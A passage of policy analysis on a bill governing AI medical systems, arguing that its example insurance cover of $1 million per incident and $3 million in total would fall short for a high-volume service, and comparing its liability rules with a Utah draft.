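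Compensation has to match the scale of the service too. The bill says insurance should reflect the number of patients, but its example of adequate cover is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, which is comparable to cover for a human specialist. If a system handled a million consultations and seriously harmed one patient in 50,000, it would harm 20 patients. At $250,000 each, their claims would total $5 million, which is $2 million more than the insurance would cover, and a small company might be unable to pay the difference. The bill's cap on non-economic damages during the provisional period would reduce what some of those patients could claim. Under Utah's draft, patients could seek the full amount from the developer or anyone else who controlled the system, which gives those parties a reason to check the company before letting it use their model.
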